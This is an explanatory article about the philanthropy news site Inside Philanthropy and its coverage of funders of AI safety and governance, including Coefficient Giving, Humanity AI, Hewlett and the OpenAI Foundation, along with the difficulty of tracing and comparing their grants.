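# Inside Philanthropy and its reporting on the funders of AI safety and AI governance

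## What is Inside Philanthropy, and how does it work?

Inside Philanthropy (IP) is an American subscription website that reports on what foundations and wealthy donors fund, how much they give and why. David Callahan, a writer on politics and wealth who had earlier co-founded the liberal think tank Demos, started it in 2013–14 and still edits it. Its reporters publish news and analysis, and its researchers compile profiles of funders for nonprofit staff who raise money. It covers, among others, the foundations and wealthy technology donors who fund work on the risks of artificial intelligence.

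Some of that work is AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. Some is AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. For example, a grant to a university lab that studies how to detect deception in a language model funds safety, while a grant to a policy group that drafts testing rules for AI companies funds governance. Many organisations do both, so any total for "AI safety giving" depends on how the person counting separates the two.

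Much of the early money for AI safety came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money or work does the most good. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an article about the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, describes the idea as funding neglected problems where a dollar can save or improve the most lives. That fits the movement's health grants well, but its interest in AI also rests on the argument that an AI catastrophe could harm a vast number of people and that few were working to prevent one. The best-known grantmaker in this circle is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) described it as a major funder of the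 effective altruism community.

### Why Callahan started it

Callahan's father founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics think tank funded by foundation grants and gifts. In an interview with Michael E. Hartmann for the website Philanthropy Daily in about 2020, Callahan said that successful grant proposals had indirectly paid the family's mortgage. He earned a doctorate in politics at Princeton, worked as managing editor of the policy journal The American Prospect, and in 1994 joined the Century Foundation, a research foundation in New York. In the late 1990s he began writing about the conservative foundations that had patiently supported think tanks for decades. He thought liberal funders were worse at this, and in 1999 he helped found Demos.

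Part of his job at Demos was raising money, which he found frustrating, mostly because he could not learn what foundations and major donors were thinking. He guessed that other fundraisers would pay for that information. He also wanted a place to ask how the influence of rich donors fits with democracy. He described the plan to Hartmann as a "dual-track agenda" that combined useful news for fundraisers with larger questions about power.

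Accounts of the launch differ by a year. Michael Massing wrote in a January 2016 essay for The New York Review of Books that Callahan created the site in 2013. In a note to readers that Inside Philanthropy (2016) published with its redesigned website, Callahan put the launch in early 2014. Demos, when it announced his departure, said that he had launched the site "in January". None of these sources explains the difference, but the most likely explanation is that Callahan built the site in 2013, his last year at Demos, and opened it to readers in January 2014.

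He paid for it with his savings, credit-card debt and a loan from his parents. A subscription cost $300 a year at first and $400 by the time of the Hartmann interview, when IP had just over 4,000 subscribers and about 20 writers, some of them part-time. If every subscriber paid full price, that would bring in around $1.6 million a year, a small budget for a newsroom that follows thousands of funders, and this limited its journalism. Massing, who admired the site, wrote that it generally did not carry out long investigations into how donors had made their money, what their giving had achieved or what goals they kept hidden. Massing wrote this ten years ago, and IP has grown since.

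### What it sells, and who pays

IP's journalism consists of news, interviews, opinion and surveys of who gives to what. IP also offers a library of explainers for newcomers, a series of long reports called the State of American Philanthropy, a Donor Advisory Center with guidance for donors, and a consulting service that does custom research for nonprofits.

The main research product is Grant Finder, a searchable collection of funder profiles. Inside Philanthropy's help page says it has more than 4,000 profiles in 100 categories. Each opens with an "IP Take", a short judgement of how the funder behaves in practice and which applicants suit it. Researchers update profiles once or twice a year, depending on the funder's size, and local funders' profiles every 12 to 18 months. Grant Finder covers only funders that give at least $150,000 a year, so it would leave out a small new donor to AI safety.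 A year-old profile may also be well out of date if the foundation's plans change every quarter.

Most of Inside Philanthropy's customers are people seeking funding. *Where We're Coming From*, a statement of its principles, says that about 60 percent of readers work in nonprofits and grantseeking, about a quarter are donors or foundation staff, and the rest are academics, consultants and journalists. Subscribers are a different group from readers, however, and Callahan told Hartmann that foundations accounted for a very small share of subscriptions. He thought the paywall worked because fundraisers, unlike readers of a general magazine, need the content to do their jobs.

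Inside Philanthropy's paywall is stricter for its profiles and reports than for its articles. In 2016 Callahan described visitors reading articles until their free page views ran out. The 2026 article on the OpenAI Foundation ends with a list headed "For Subscribers Only", which includes a profile of the foundation, a guide to technology philanthropists and a report on giving by the technology industry. Researchers on AI funding who quote IP without subscribing have therefore probably read its articles but not the material that its analysts keep up to date.

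### Editorial standards and independence

Inside Philanthropy (IP) is a for-profit company with no outside investors. It says that it accepts no money from the foundations and donors it covers, apart from ordinary subscription fees, and that they cannot influence its coverage. Most of its revenue comes from subscriptions, and a little comes from advertising, sponsored articles and consulting. IP labels sponsored content and refuses all advertising from grantmaking foundations and major individual donors.

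This is unusual in the trade. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, its older competitor, is funded mainly by advertising, subscriptions and training, but it also seeks philanthropic gifts and has a written policy to protect its journalism from donors' influence. IP doesn't need such a policy for grants, but it has other weak points. Its advertising rule names foundations and individual donors but not companies, so an AI company selling software to nonprofits could apparently buy ads unless IP counted it as a donor. IP also sells consulting to nonprofits that hope for grants from the funders it writes about. Because it depends on fundraisers, it has a commercial reason to stay on speaking terms with the funders they want to meet.

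In 2021, while editing IP, Callahan also founded Blue Tent, a research service that recommends nonprofits, electoral groups and candidates to progressive donors. His profile on Blue Tent's website, *David Callahan*, discloses both roles. No evidence has come to light that the service has shaped IP's reporting, but through it the editor of a publication about donors has also advised some of them.

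Under IP's principles, a writer with a conflict of this sort should step aside from the story or disclose the connection "when appropriate". The conflicts listed include family ties, investments and jobs. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, has a firmer rule. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning funds built around AI or shares in individual companies the publication covers. IP's principles also state that its writers "almost always bring a distinct point of view" and make a fairer society the primary goal of tax-deductible giving, so readers can expect argument mixed in with the reporting.

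IP has begun to use AI in its own work. The article on the OpenAI Foundation, dated June 23, 2026, carries the byline "IP Staff" and ends by disclosing that it was "written with assistance from AI". The disclosure does not specify whether a model did the research, drafted the text or only polished it, and there is no named author to ask. IP also states that its Grant Finder researchers sometimes use AI-assisted analysis alongside tax filings, public records and press reports. Yet the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), which offers its members a discount on subscriptions, promotes the site in an undated listing, INN's *Inside Philanthropy*, as a source of information from "experienced reporters and researchers, not AI". The listing may predate IP's use of AI. IP's published summary of its editorial standards covers sourcing, fact-checking, corrections, the labelling of opinion and conflicts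 of interest, but does not mention AI.

### How a reporter traces a funder's money

A reporter who wants to know which AI safety groups a technology billionaire supports first has to find out which channels the money goes through, because American law requires extensive disclosure from some and almost none from others.

The most open channel is the private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one donor, family or company and must generally pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year. Many foundations publish an online database of grants that is quick to search and often includes a grant's purpose, but the funder decides what goes into it.

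Readers can check the database against funders' tax returns, which are public. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists the recipient, purpose and amount of every grant paid, according to OpenGrants' *Finding and Qualifying Funding*. Other charities file the ordinary Form 990, which lists only grants above a set threshold. GrantStation, a directory of funders, says the list is in Part XIV or an attachment on recent 990-PFs, and in Schedule I on the 990. It recommends using the copies on the website of the news organisation ProPublica, which it says are more current than the tax agency's own.

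An organization with "foundation" in its name may file the ordinary Form 990, which may not list its smaller grants. The OpenAI Foundation filed that form for 2024.

Returns also arrive late. Access Philanthropy's *About Those 990PFs…* (2022) quotes Candid, the main American collector of this data, as saying that comprehensive figures used to reach it 18 months to two years after the end of a year, but that the wait grew closer to three years after 2020. With a three-year wait, a grant paid in January 2024 would enter the data around the end of 2027. AI funding can change greatly in that time. OpenAI Foundation's *2024 IRS990 OpenAI* lists total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024. Ten months later, the company's restructuring gave the same nonprofit a stake worth about $130 billion.

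Donor-advised funds cause a different problem, because they can hide which donor was behind a grant. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later asks the charity to make grants, with no required yearly payout. The charity must report where its grants go, but not which donor was behind each one. If a billionaire's foundation puts $50 million into such an account, its 990-PF will show a $50 million grant to the charity, and the charity's own return will show thousands of grants from thousands of donors. Although both returns are accurate, a reporter cannot use them to connect the billionaire to any particular AI safety group.

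Donors move large sums through donor-advised funds. Inside Philanthropy's *The Nation's Richest Are Moving Enormous Sums Via LLCs and DAFs* found that Google co-founder Larry Page's $6.8 billion foundation had put 97.8 percent of its payout in recent years into a donor-advised fund. Even researchers with better data than a reporter's struggle to trace where such money goes next. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) wrote in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* that there is plenty of information about the money entering these funds and relatively little about what it ends up supporting.

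Limited liability companies (LLCs) disclose even less. An LLC is an ordinary business structure that lets a donor make grants, invest in companies and fund politics, and also take the money back. LLCs are popular with technology billionaires, which makes them important for AI. Inside Philanthropy's *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC?* ranks these companies by openness. Those that also run a foundation, such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, rank highest because at least the foundation's share of the giving appears in a tax return. Groups such as MacKenzie Scott's Yield Giving, which had a detailed public database but no foundation, rank lower because there was no legal filing to check the database against. Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective ranks lower still because it named some recipients but gave no totals or amounts. Donors nobody has heard of rank last. Giving programs that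 a company runs from its own budget, including any at AI companies, are just as hard to follow because they file no return of grants.

Announcements make up for some of the delay because they are published immediately. But they record intentions, and a pledge may change or take years to pay out. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but had not yet paid them. A careful reporter counts money promised, awarded and paid separately.

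IP puts so much effort into interviews because only people can explain why a funder chose one group over another. Interviews are hard to get, and what people say in them is hard to assess. Sherman recalled in *The Triumph of Philanthropy* that when he reported on the Ford Foundation in 2006, nearly all his sources insisted on speaking off the record, and the foundation's president at first declined to talk, then gave him ten minutes by telephone. Callahan once observed, in a remark that Massing quoted, that nonprofits are "wary of biting the hands that feed them". In AI safety, a few funders supply much of the money, so a researcher who criticises one of them in print may have few others to turn to.

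## What has it reported about the foundations that fund AI safety and governance?

In early 2026 IP published a guide titled "Who's Funding AI Regulation and Safety?" It begins by describing philanthropy's relationship with AI as complicated, and first covers donors who want more AI. Some have funded AI research in science and medicine, where the technology helped develop COVID-19 vaccines. Others, mostly technology funders such as the new OpenAI Foundation, fund nonprofits' access to AI and training in how to use it.

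A count of AI safety funders has to exclude both groups. The guide links to an earlier IP story about funders who hoped AI would find low-cost cancer treatments, for example, and their money does nothing to prevent harm from AI systems. Totals for "AI philanthropy" often mix safety funding with other AI giving. In March 2019, Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* cited The Chronicle of Philanthropy's count of some $583 million in donations to the AI field since 2015. The same passage mentioned gifts from car companies, technology companies and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, so much of that money probably went to developing AI.

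Longterm Wiki, a reference site that covers AI safety, has a copy of the guide with the site's own summary above IP's text. The summary calls the guide investigative journalism that raises questions about private influence on AI policy, but that description is Longterm Wiki's, not IP's.

IP has argued since at least 2016 that companies have much more money for building AI than donors have for making it safe. In its 2019 article, it added government money to the comparison and judged that corporate and government money together "vastly overshadowed" spending on oversight. Some funders agree. Mike Kubzansky, the outgoing chief executive of Omidyar Network, said in 2026 that big technology companies will always outspend philanthropy, according to the Indiana newspaper The Republic. The foundations below therefore mostly pay for research, policy advice and advocacy, which cost far less than training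 a large model.

### Humanity AI and the two foundations that chair it

Ten American funders announced Humanity AI on October 14, 2025, and committed $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025).

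Each member promised grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. The founders used "security", the area that sounds closest to AI safety, in a broad sense. MacArthur's examples were driverless cars and automated credit decisions, and Omidyar Network's were risks to sectors such as climate and energy. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies. A person could accept this argument about who should control AI companies without believing that AI might escape human control.

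Members can pay into a pooled fund or make "aligned" grants from their own budgets. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pooled fund as fiscal sponsor, meaning that it holds the money and makes grants for a project that is not itself a charity. Adding up tax returns can count pooled money twice. If Ford pays $1 million into the pool and the pool then gives $1 million to a think tank, the same money appears on two returns, for an apparent total of $2 million.

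The founders did not announce how much of the $500 million would go through each channel. They described the money as new investment, which is hard to check for aligned grants because an outsider can't know what a foundation would have funded anyway.

Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. The total in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million that did not yet have recipients and was for an open call later in the summer. The other $8 million had been awarded. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will begin with community meetings in public libraries.

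Several of these grants clearly pay for AI governance work. The Center for Democracy and Technology received its $500,000 for legislative and regulatory work on civil rights, and the AI Now Institute was funded for policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government. Others are less closely related to governance. Kinfolk Tech works on art, technology and collective memory, and Student Defense will write guidance for colleges adopting AI. No grant's stated purpose is technical research on controlling advanced AI.

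The MacArthur Foundation's own $10 million in aligned grants leans more towards policy research. The foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $2 million each for AI Now's work on national security, the Brookings Institution's AI programme and a global forum at the London School of Economics. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each, and Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each. AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center also received pooled grants. MacArthur also has a standing programme, which its *Technology in the Public Interest* describes as support for evaluating and auditing AI and holding its makers accountable.

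IP's database was slow to reflect this. In March 2026, the overview at the top of its MacArthur profile listed climate change, criminal justice, Nigeria, the arts and other interests, but not AI. In the "IP Take", IP told applicants that MacArthur's current Big Bets, its largest programmes, would end in 2026 and that news of its next interests would come "in the coming years". But MacArthur had said five months earlier, when Humanity AI launched, that it was hiring a director for a new Big Bet on AI and the workforce.

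Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, had entered the field earlier. Omidyar Network (2023) announced an "initial" $30 million for organisations working on the responsible development of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the money would prioritise immediate risks over existential ones. An immediate risk might be hiring software that rejects qualified applicants because of their race, while an existential risk threatens humanity's survival. In 2026, The Republic still put the portfolio at $30 million.

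### Hewlett, from cybersecurity to AI

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which was not among Humanity AI's ten founders, came to AI through an earlier cybersecurity programme. IP's coverage of that programme is a good example of how the publication argues with a funder.

Hewlett launched its Cyber Initiative in April 2014 with $20 million. Later that year it pledged another $45 million, split equally between MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. In December 2014 IP published *Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity*, which praised the foundation for building up a field that other donors had neglected and for moving quickly when the threat grew. But IP doubted that universities were the right place for the money. It argued that overhead costs can absorb much of a grant and that academics work slowly, while hackers can invent new viruses in less time than a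 journal takes to review an article.

IP wrote that "if we were writing the checks," the large grants would go to policy groups that could move fast and the small ones to academics. Hewlett had done the reverse, giving think tanks about $2 million. IP attributed this to Hewlett's president, Larry Kramer, being an academic who had just been dean of Stanford's law school. It did not comment on Stanford being one of the three recipients.

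IP's advice to pay policy groups first had a weakness. Think tanks hire people trained at universities, and in 2014 few people knew both the technology and the policy. Following the advice might have produced reports sooner, but it would not have added many experts to write them.

IP returned to the subject in February 2018 with *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*, which reported that Hewlett was committing another $50 million. Hewlett's revised strategy included training experts at universities and supporting institutions that could respond quickly to policymakers. The second aim resembles what IP had asked for, although there is no sign that Hewlett got the idea from IP. The 2018 article was much friendlier than the earlier one. It called the initiative "remarkably prescient", gave Kramer the last word and did not ask what the $45 million for universities had achieved.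 It also put the ten-year total at more than $130 million, but the $67 million it said Hewlett had awarded through 2017 and the new $50 million add up to only $117 million, a gap that needs explaining.

Hewlett's new programme is similar. On July 16, 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which aims to give $100 million through 2031. It will fund work to protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI, reduce the security risks of new technologies, and help governments write rules. Eli Sugarman, who once directed the Cyber Initiative, is running it while it starts up. The foundation had made $10 million in exploratory grants in February, to recipients including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, and planned $10 million more by the end of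 the year. Both named recipients do policy work inside a university, which partly avoids the choice IP posed in 2014.

Hewlett is giving less than Humanity AI has promised, but more of its programme fits the usual meaning of AI safety because it deals with catastrophic misuse, such as an AI-assisted attack on a water system. Hewlett's $100 million also covers biotechnology and quantum computing, so not all of it is AI funding.

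### IP's early reporting on Open Philanthropy

IP wrote about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety, while the funder's AI programme was still small. In September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* covered its $5.5 million grant to start the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had by then given about $7.5 million in total to AI safety.

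Stuart Russell, who leads the centre, studies how to make an AI system's goals match what people want. IP explained the problem with one of his examples: a machine told to clean a bathroom might use a white dress as a rag, because it lacks the information that the dress is worth more than a clean bathroom. Russell suggested building systems that learn what people value from their behaviour.

IP thought this was a "worthy opening for private philanthropy" because the research was risky and had few other backers, foundations could move more flexibly than government, and companies chasing profits were unlikely to slow down for safety. IP was less impressed with the funder's structure, and found Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and the charity evaluator GiveWell, "kind of a confusing entity" despite how much it published about itself.

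By March 2019 the total had grown about fifteenfold, to more than $110 million. Half of that was a $55 million grant to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. IP wrote that the grant may have made Open Philanthropy the largest funder of AI oversight.

In that article Luke Muehlhauser, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained how it chose causes. It asked how important a problem was, how much attention other funders already gave it (neglectedness) and whether money could make a difference (tractability). AI scored well on the first two, but its tractability was uncertain. Open Philanthropy accepted that uncertainty because it practices what it calls hits-based giving, which tolerates many failures for the sake of a few large successes. For example, if a funder makes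 ten equal grants and nine achieve nothing, but the tenth does good worth twenty times its cost, the ten together have done twice as much good as they cost.

When IP's writer asked why climate change was not a more obvious catastrophe to work on, a spokesman said Open Philanthropy had given millions to climate work but had found other causes more neglected and tractable. Muehlhauser also described unmet demand in Washington for advice on AI. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a former official at the intelligence research agency IARPA, proposed to meet that demand.

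Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms the amount and dates the award to January 2019. It also gives two facts that IP left out. The grant ran over five years, averaging $11 million a year, so Georgetown had presumably not yet received most of the money that IP counted as given. Muehlhauser was also the grant's investigator, the staff member who had assessed it. Everyone IP interviewed for the article worked for Open Philanthropy. The article explains the funder's reasoning clearly and accurately, but it includes no independent view on whether $55 million for one new think tank was a good idea.

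### What Coefficient Giving spends now

IP continued to cover Open Philanthropy's work outside AI. An Open Philanthropy newsletter pointed readers to an IP report on the funder's new Abundance and Growth Fund. By then, Open Philanthropy's AI giving had become much larger than anything IP described in 2019.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum for people seeking or giving money, reports 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, totaling $400 million, and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. Another version, on the funding platform Manifund, gives the 2025 total as $409 million. In both, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 70 percent of the giving listed for 2025, though some money appears twice because one funder in the table may give to another.

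These are estimates. The bulletin's compiler, who began without much knowledge of the field, added up the public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. The total leaves out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, so the true figure may be higher. The total may also overstate what recipients received during the year, if a five-year award like CSET's counts in full in its first year.

Single grants show the scale more reliably. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in November 2025. That grant was larger than Omidyar Network's whole generative AI portfolio. Semafor also reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. If the bulletin's forecast is right, about half of that will go to AI safety.

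Coefficient Giving still argues that the field is neglected. In October 2025 it appealed for more donors and compared AI safety with climate change, the cause IP's writer had asked about six years earlier. It put philanthropic funding to limit climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as funding for AI safety. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The bulletin's 2025 figures add up to about $550 million, which is consistent with that range, even though a funder looking for partners has a reason to make its field look underfunded.

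### Why the totals are hard to compare

| Funder | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million in 2025 | Public AI safety grants from two of its funds |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Planned grants by ten members in five areas |
| MacArthur | $10 million | First aligned grants, part of Humanity AI's effort |
| Hewlett | $100 million through 2031 | Planned grants on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing |
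| Omidyar Network | $30 million, announced in 2023 | Generative AI portfolio |

Humanity AI's $500 million is the largest figure in the table, but it covers five years. Spread evenly, it comes to $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 and a tenth of what Coefficient Giving is expected to give in 2026, according to the bulletin. The $500 million is also a pledge, whereas Coefficient Giving's 2025 total is for grants already made.

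The gap is wider for safety in the narrow sense. Humanity AI has not said how it will divide its money among its five areas. If each got an equal share, security would receive $20 million a year, one-twentieth of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total, and some of that would go to problems such as unfair credit decisions. A researcher who wants to test whether a model can deceive its operators is far more likely to get money from Coefficient Giving, but a union that wants a say in how employers use AI is more likely to get it from Humanity AI, since most of Coefficient Giving's $400 million was never meant for that kind of work.

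Neither group's list is the only correct one. The bulletin leaves out Humanity AI, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Hewlett, even though Hewlett's programme deals with AI-enabled attacks and MacArthur funds audits of AI systems. The split predates these totals. In August 2023, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* described Ford's support for fighting algorithmic bias against disabled people, and a $26 million AI ethics initiative with money from Hewlett and the Omidyar Group. It also said that Open Philanthropy had provided most of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which had warned that AI could cause human extinction. IP's guide puts "regulation and safety" together in its title, which suits a general reader but makes it easy to add up grants with very different purposes.

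IP's coverage was at first roughly proportional to the funding. When it wrote about Hewlett's cybersecurity programme in 2018 and Open Philanthropy's AI programme in 2019, each programme totalled between $100 million and $140 million, and each got a full article. But in 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made AI safety grants worth four times what Hewlett plans to spend on emerging technology by 2031. A reader who relied on IP's 2016 and 2019 articles would badly underestimate Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding.

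However, strictly proportional coverage would not suit IP's subscribers who are seeking grants. The bulletin notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, though it also takes applications. Humanity AI's $10 million open call is tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's funding, but a small nonprofit that has never worked on AI safety probably has a better chance of getting some of it.

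## What has it reported about the fortunes made from AI?

In late 2025 IP published "5 questions about the new OpenAI Foundation", an article about a charity whose wealth comes almost entirely from one AI company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a for-profit business under it. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the company. That stake was then worth about $130 billion, which made the foundation much richer on paper than the Gates Foundation.

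Although a 26 percent stake doesn't normally give a shareholder control of a company, the OpenAI Foundation can control the company because it appoints every director and may replace any of them at any time. OpenAI tells its critics that the nonprofit therefore keeps control, and the foundation repeated this in September 2026.

The watchdog groups in IP's article were concerned that almost all of the foundation's directors, who hold this power, also sit on the company's board. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model before its safety tests are complete. The company's directors have to consider lost sales, while the foundation's directors are supposed to ask whether an early release serves the charity's mission. If they are the same people, nobody independent can overrule them.

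IP also projected that the foundation's stake would be worth $260 billion if OpenAI reached a valuation of $1 trillion. This assumes that the foundation will still own 26 percent, but when a company raises money by selling new shares, every existing owner's percentage shrinks. If OpenAI sold new shares that made up 10 percent of the company after the sale, the foundation would own 23.4 percent, worth $234 billion at the same valuation.

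This could happen soon, because OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Depending on their terms, those rights could restore some of the percentage the foundation loses.

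### Who decides, and what the foundation has paid

Inside Philanthropy profiled eight directors and three programme heads in "12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation", published in June 2026. The list opened with the post of executive director, which the foundation had not yet filled.

Seven of the foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had votes on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, attended the board's meetings only as an observer. Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's models and can demand fixes or a delay before a release. This committee may matter more for AI safety than any grant the foundation makes.

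OpenAI had said that a second director would join Kolter as an observer within a year. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano on those terms and put him on the safety committee. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and advises the US government's centre for AI standards. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he is not a complete outsider.

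Two months earlier, the OpenAI Foundation had announced two new directors who sit on both boards: David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY. If nobody has left since June, nine of eleven directors now sit on both boards, up from seven of eight. The foundation has kept its promise about observers, but the watchdogs' objection still applies to most of the board.

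The executive director's post also still appears to be empty. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced the search in March in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026). IP called the post "the most important hire OpenAI hasn't made". At the start of October, the recent news on the OpenAI Foundation's homepage included no appointment.

IP was careful to separate the grants that the foundation had made from those it had only promised. In June they stood as follows.

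| Programme | Amount | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first round | $50 million | Announced: $40.5 million in December 2025, $9.5 million in June |
| People-First AI Fund, second round | $50 million | Planned for later in 2026 |
| Life sciences, mainly Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Forthcoming |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Close to final, nothing paid |
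| Economic futures | $250 million | Initial commitment |
| Curing disease and AI resilience, long term | $25 billion | Commitment |

Bret Taylor had also spoken of giving $1 billion in 2026. Excluding the December grants and the long-term commitment, the table totals about $540 million, so as of June, purposes had been announced for only a little over half of that $1 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation has since awarded the second round of its community fund, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for social services, the arts and local journalism. The most recent figures for the foundation's total grants come from a weak source, 理财随手记's *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site Sina that discloses it was generated by AI. It puts approved grants at $1 billion for the first eight months of 2026, with several hundred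 million dollars already paid. If that is correct, the foundation's giving has sped up a great deal since IP's article, but the figures need to be checked against the foundation's accounts.

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave only about $41 million, or 0.025 percent of what its OpenAI holdings were worth at the end of the year. The 5 percent rule would require a private foundation of the same size to pay out around $8.4 billion a year, but it does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity. The comparison is also a little unfair because OpenAI is still private and its shares are hard to sell, though that excuse will weaken if the company goes public.

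The resilience programme is the closest of these to AI safety. Its $130 million is about a third of the total of Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025, but it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on children as well as model safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme. A researcher who used one of its grants to test OpenAI's models would be funded by a charity that loses money when OpenAI's shares fall.

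### The same doubts in the Chronicle

Many people in philanthropy shared IP's doubts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (January 2026) raised the same concerns about shared directors and an endowment made up of one company's shares. IP had published its five questions a little earlier. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that now has more than 60 member organisations, had been making these objections before either publication did, ever since OpenAI considered ending nonprofit control altogether.

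The Chronicle had more evidence. It quoted Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who compared the restructuring with the conversion of Californian health insurers in the 1990s. When those nonprofits became companies, their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards. OpenAI's assets instead stayed with a charity that shares its leaders with the company. The Chronicle also described the lack of a payout requirement and reported that OpenAI, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, had subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics to look for ties to him. IP's June article mentions neither, and it attributes the concerns about the boards to unnamed "AI watchdog groups".

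OpenAI did not answer the Chronicle's questions, but the article included Bret Taylor's earlier argument that a more successful company would make the nonprofit's stake more valuable and so pay for more charity. It also reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved the arrangement with conditions. One critic in the coalition, the community organising network PICO California, had accepted a $450,000 grant and told the Chronicle that the grant put no special limits on its advocacy.

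Some of the critics want something from the foundation. Don Howard, the president of the James Irvine Foundation, called its first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits", and nonprofits would benefit from larger ones. IP also interviewed Howard, for a different article about low-income workers and AI. The two publications share sources as well as readers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

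IP adds detail about the individuals involved. In June it reported that Sue Desmond-Hellmann once ran the Gates Foundation, and that Jacob Trefethen, who leads the life sciences programme, directed more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving. It also covers the directors' personal giving. Altman reportedly gave $14 million to a study of basic income, which pays people cash without conditions. IP's Mike Scutari judged that Altman's giving was mostly about "addressing the messes that AI will cause" rather than creating the abundance he has promised.

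### How much will the new AI donors give?

IP treats large share sales as news about donors. When the rocket company SpaceX went public in 2026, IP published "How 8 Top SpaceX IPO Winners Give" and a separate article on one of them, the investor Antonio Gracias. Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to follow, and the number of possible donors there was much larger because thousands of employees also owned shares.

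In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published an essay that started a long argument among fundraisers. She estimated that wealth from the leading American AI companies could produce between $37 billion and $100 billion in new giving every year. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so the new giving would add between 6 and 16 percent to the national total.

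IP covered the subject in "4 Questions We Have About the Imminent AI Giving Gold Rush" and in an interview with Nicole Taylor of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It also published Michael Kavate's "Are AI Donors Unicorns?", which argued against expecting so much from these donors.

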